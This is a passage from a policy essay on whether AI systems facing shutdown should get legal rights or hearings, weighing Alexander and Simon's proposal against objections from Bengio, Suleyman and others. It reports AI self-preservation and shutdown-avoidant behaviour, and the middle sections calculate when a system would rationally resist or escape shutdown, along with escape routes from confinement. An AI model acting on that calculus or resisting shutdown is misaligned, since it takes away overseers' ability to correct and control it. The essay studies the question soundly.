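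A hospital can also watch a patient and notice that he is well. The Court relied partly on this in *Addington*, where it expected doctors, relatives and friends to catch a mistaken commitment. Nobody can observe how a system behaves while it is shut down. To learn anything new, engineers would have to run it in isolation or study its weights, so the board would need to order such tests before each review.

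### The case against rights

Several prominent people in AI think giving AI systems rights would be dangerous even with an off-switch. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told *The Guardian* in December 2025 that models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down" (*AI showing signs of self-preservation*).

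Suleyman worries more about what the system believes. He writes that controlling an AI more capable than all of humanity would already be an immense challenge, and that it "may well be impossible" if the AI also believed that it was conscious and had rights. He asks readers to imagine the Hugging Face attackers thinking that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. He also cares about suffering. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reported that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would want everyone to stop developing AI until they could design the consciousness out.

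The physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed the question at Davos in January 2026. Alexander and Simon cite their discussion under a title that calls granting robots rights and then making superintelligence "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history". If a society granted rights first, it would be less free to act against a far more powerful system when one arrived, and it might not be able to take the rights back.

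In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject the idea that today's frontier systems could be natural persons. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. They argue that even if these networks were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, particularly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms.

Bengio's sentence describes a real practical danger, though it overstates the law, since governments detain people with rights every day. In the Gulf drilling case, a judge blocked a government order within a month. If AI persons could sue, a system's representative could seek the same kind of injunction, and one mistaken ruling might put a system back online that no one could stop again. Thousands of systems could also file at once and have better lawyers than the government.

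Companies might also misuse an AI system's claim to a hearing. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) recounts how Character.AI, sued over a fourteen-year-old's suicide, argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive. The judge did not accept this. A provider that had lost its own challenge to a shutdown could similarly try again by claiming a hearing for the model.

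Congress could adopt much of Alexander and Simon's procedure without recognizing any AI as a person. It could bar officials from deleting a stopped system's weights and state without a hearing, appoint an advocate to argue for preserving them, and require regular reviews. Animal welfare laws already protect animals without making them legal persons. The system would have no standing to sue, which removes most of the danger that worries Bengio. The drawback, at least for Alexander and Simon, is that a later Congress could repeal the protection, and a capable system would take that into account.

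### Whether a promise would make a system resist less

Alexander and Simon's best reply to Bengio is that a court order doesn't shut down a system that resists. A capable system has strong reason to resist if it expects deletion, but it may cooperate if it expects a fair review and a return to operation.

Alexander and Simon draw on the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot cares only about the human's goals, and it has an incentive to wait if it is unsure what they are and expects the human to choose sensibly. Alexander and Simon extend the idea to a system with a stake in its own survival, which weighs what it would lose by being switched off. A credible promise to switch it back on would reduce that loss.

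Suppose, for illustration, that running freely is worth 100 to the system and deletion is worth 0. If a shutdown means deletion, even a 1% chance of escaping makes resistance worthwhile. Now suppose the government promises a review, and the system estimates that it has a 50% chance of being switched back on. If coming back late and somewhat altered is worth 80, complying is worth 40. The promise therefore removes the reason to resist unless the system's chance of escaping is above 40%, assuming a failed escape still leads to deletion.

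But if the system puts its chance of returning at only 10%, complying is worth 8, and it should resist whenever its chance of escaping is above 8%. It has reasons to doubt that it would return, since developers often deceive models in tests, a later government might break the promise, and the company storing the weights might go bankrupt.

At the other extreme, a system with a 90% chance of escaping should resist even if it fully believes the promise, because a guaranteed return is worth only 80. The promise therefore works best on moderately capable systems and may fail on those that could kill everyone.

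It also fails if it protects a system that resists and loses, because that system would still get its review, again worth 40, and so would risk nothing by trying to escape first. The law would have to treat resistance more harshly than cooperation. Alexander and Simon leave some room for this by allowing deletion after a trial for grave crimes, but they are unsure whether deletion would be an acceptable punishment for a system that failed to report its own dangerous tendencies.

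All these figures depend on the assumption that the system values its own existence. It might care only about finishing a task, and if the task is due by Friday, a promise to restart the system next year is no use to it. Suleyman mentions that in the Hugging Face attack, one agent was to proceed only if it accepted what the agents called "permadeath". This may have been little more than gaming slang, but it suggests that self-preservation doesn't always drive such systems.

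A system might also care about its goals more than its survival. If officials suspended it because those goals were dangerous, they would probably want to retrain it before letting it return, and the system might regard the retrained version as a different system with its memories. This is the weakest point in the reply, because the government can safely promise to restore the system only after changing the goals it may most want to keep.

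Researchers could test part of this now. Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights responds partly to "shutdown-avoidant behaviors", according to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*. They could put a model in situations that end in a shutdown, tell it about the promise in half of them, and compare how often it resists. Less resistance when the model knows about the promise would be some evidence for Alexander and Simon's view, though a model that recognized the test might behave well regardless. Anthropic also hasn't promised to run the old models again.

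### If the suspension never ends

Alexander and Simon concede that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. They would therefore put the burden on the government at each review, and they suggest it might have to spend a certain amount each year finding a way to return suspended systems to society.

Experience with reviewing the confinement of humans is discouraging. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), which Alexander and Simon cite as a precedent for confinement based on future risk, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Kansas to keep a sex offender confined after his prison sentence, with a yearly review. Minnesota committed more than 700 people under a similar law, and by 2015, after about twenty years, it had not fully discharged any of them. A federal judge ruled the programme unconstitutional that year, but an appeals court reversed the ruling. Officials do not want to be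 responsible for a release that goes wrong, and they would be right to hesitate over releasing an AI system that might kill millions.

Putting the whole burden on the government could therefore produce either a meaningless review or a reckless release. It would be better to make the government prove that it has retested the system and seriously looked for a remedy. It shouldn't have to prove that restoring the system would cause a catastrophe, because it usually couldn't, and one wrong release might kill everyone. A system that failed the tests would stay off, possibly forever, and lawmakers should acknowledge that this is a grave loss if the system is a person.

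Alexander and Simon suggest a milder form of confinement, in which the system keeps running in a virtual world of its choice. This would suit a system that had committed fraud, but it would be much too risky for one that could find an unknown flaw in the software confining it or persuade a guard to open a connection.

A system that is shut down for good but kept in storage still poses some danger, because somebody might steal it. If the chance of theft is 1% each year, the chance over thirty years is about 26%. That risk alone wouldn't justify deleting most stored systems, but deletion would be justified if somebody were about to steal a system that could kill millions, even if the system were a person. Alexander and Simon quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a defender of AI rights, who would allow the deletion of a possible person "in an emergency with other lives at stake". The system's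 representative could still demand reasons after the deletion, but winning the case would not bring the system back.
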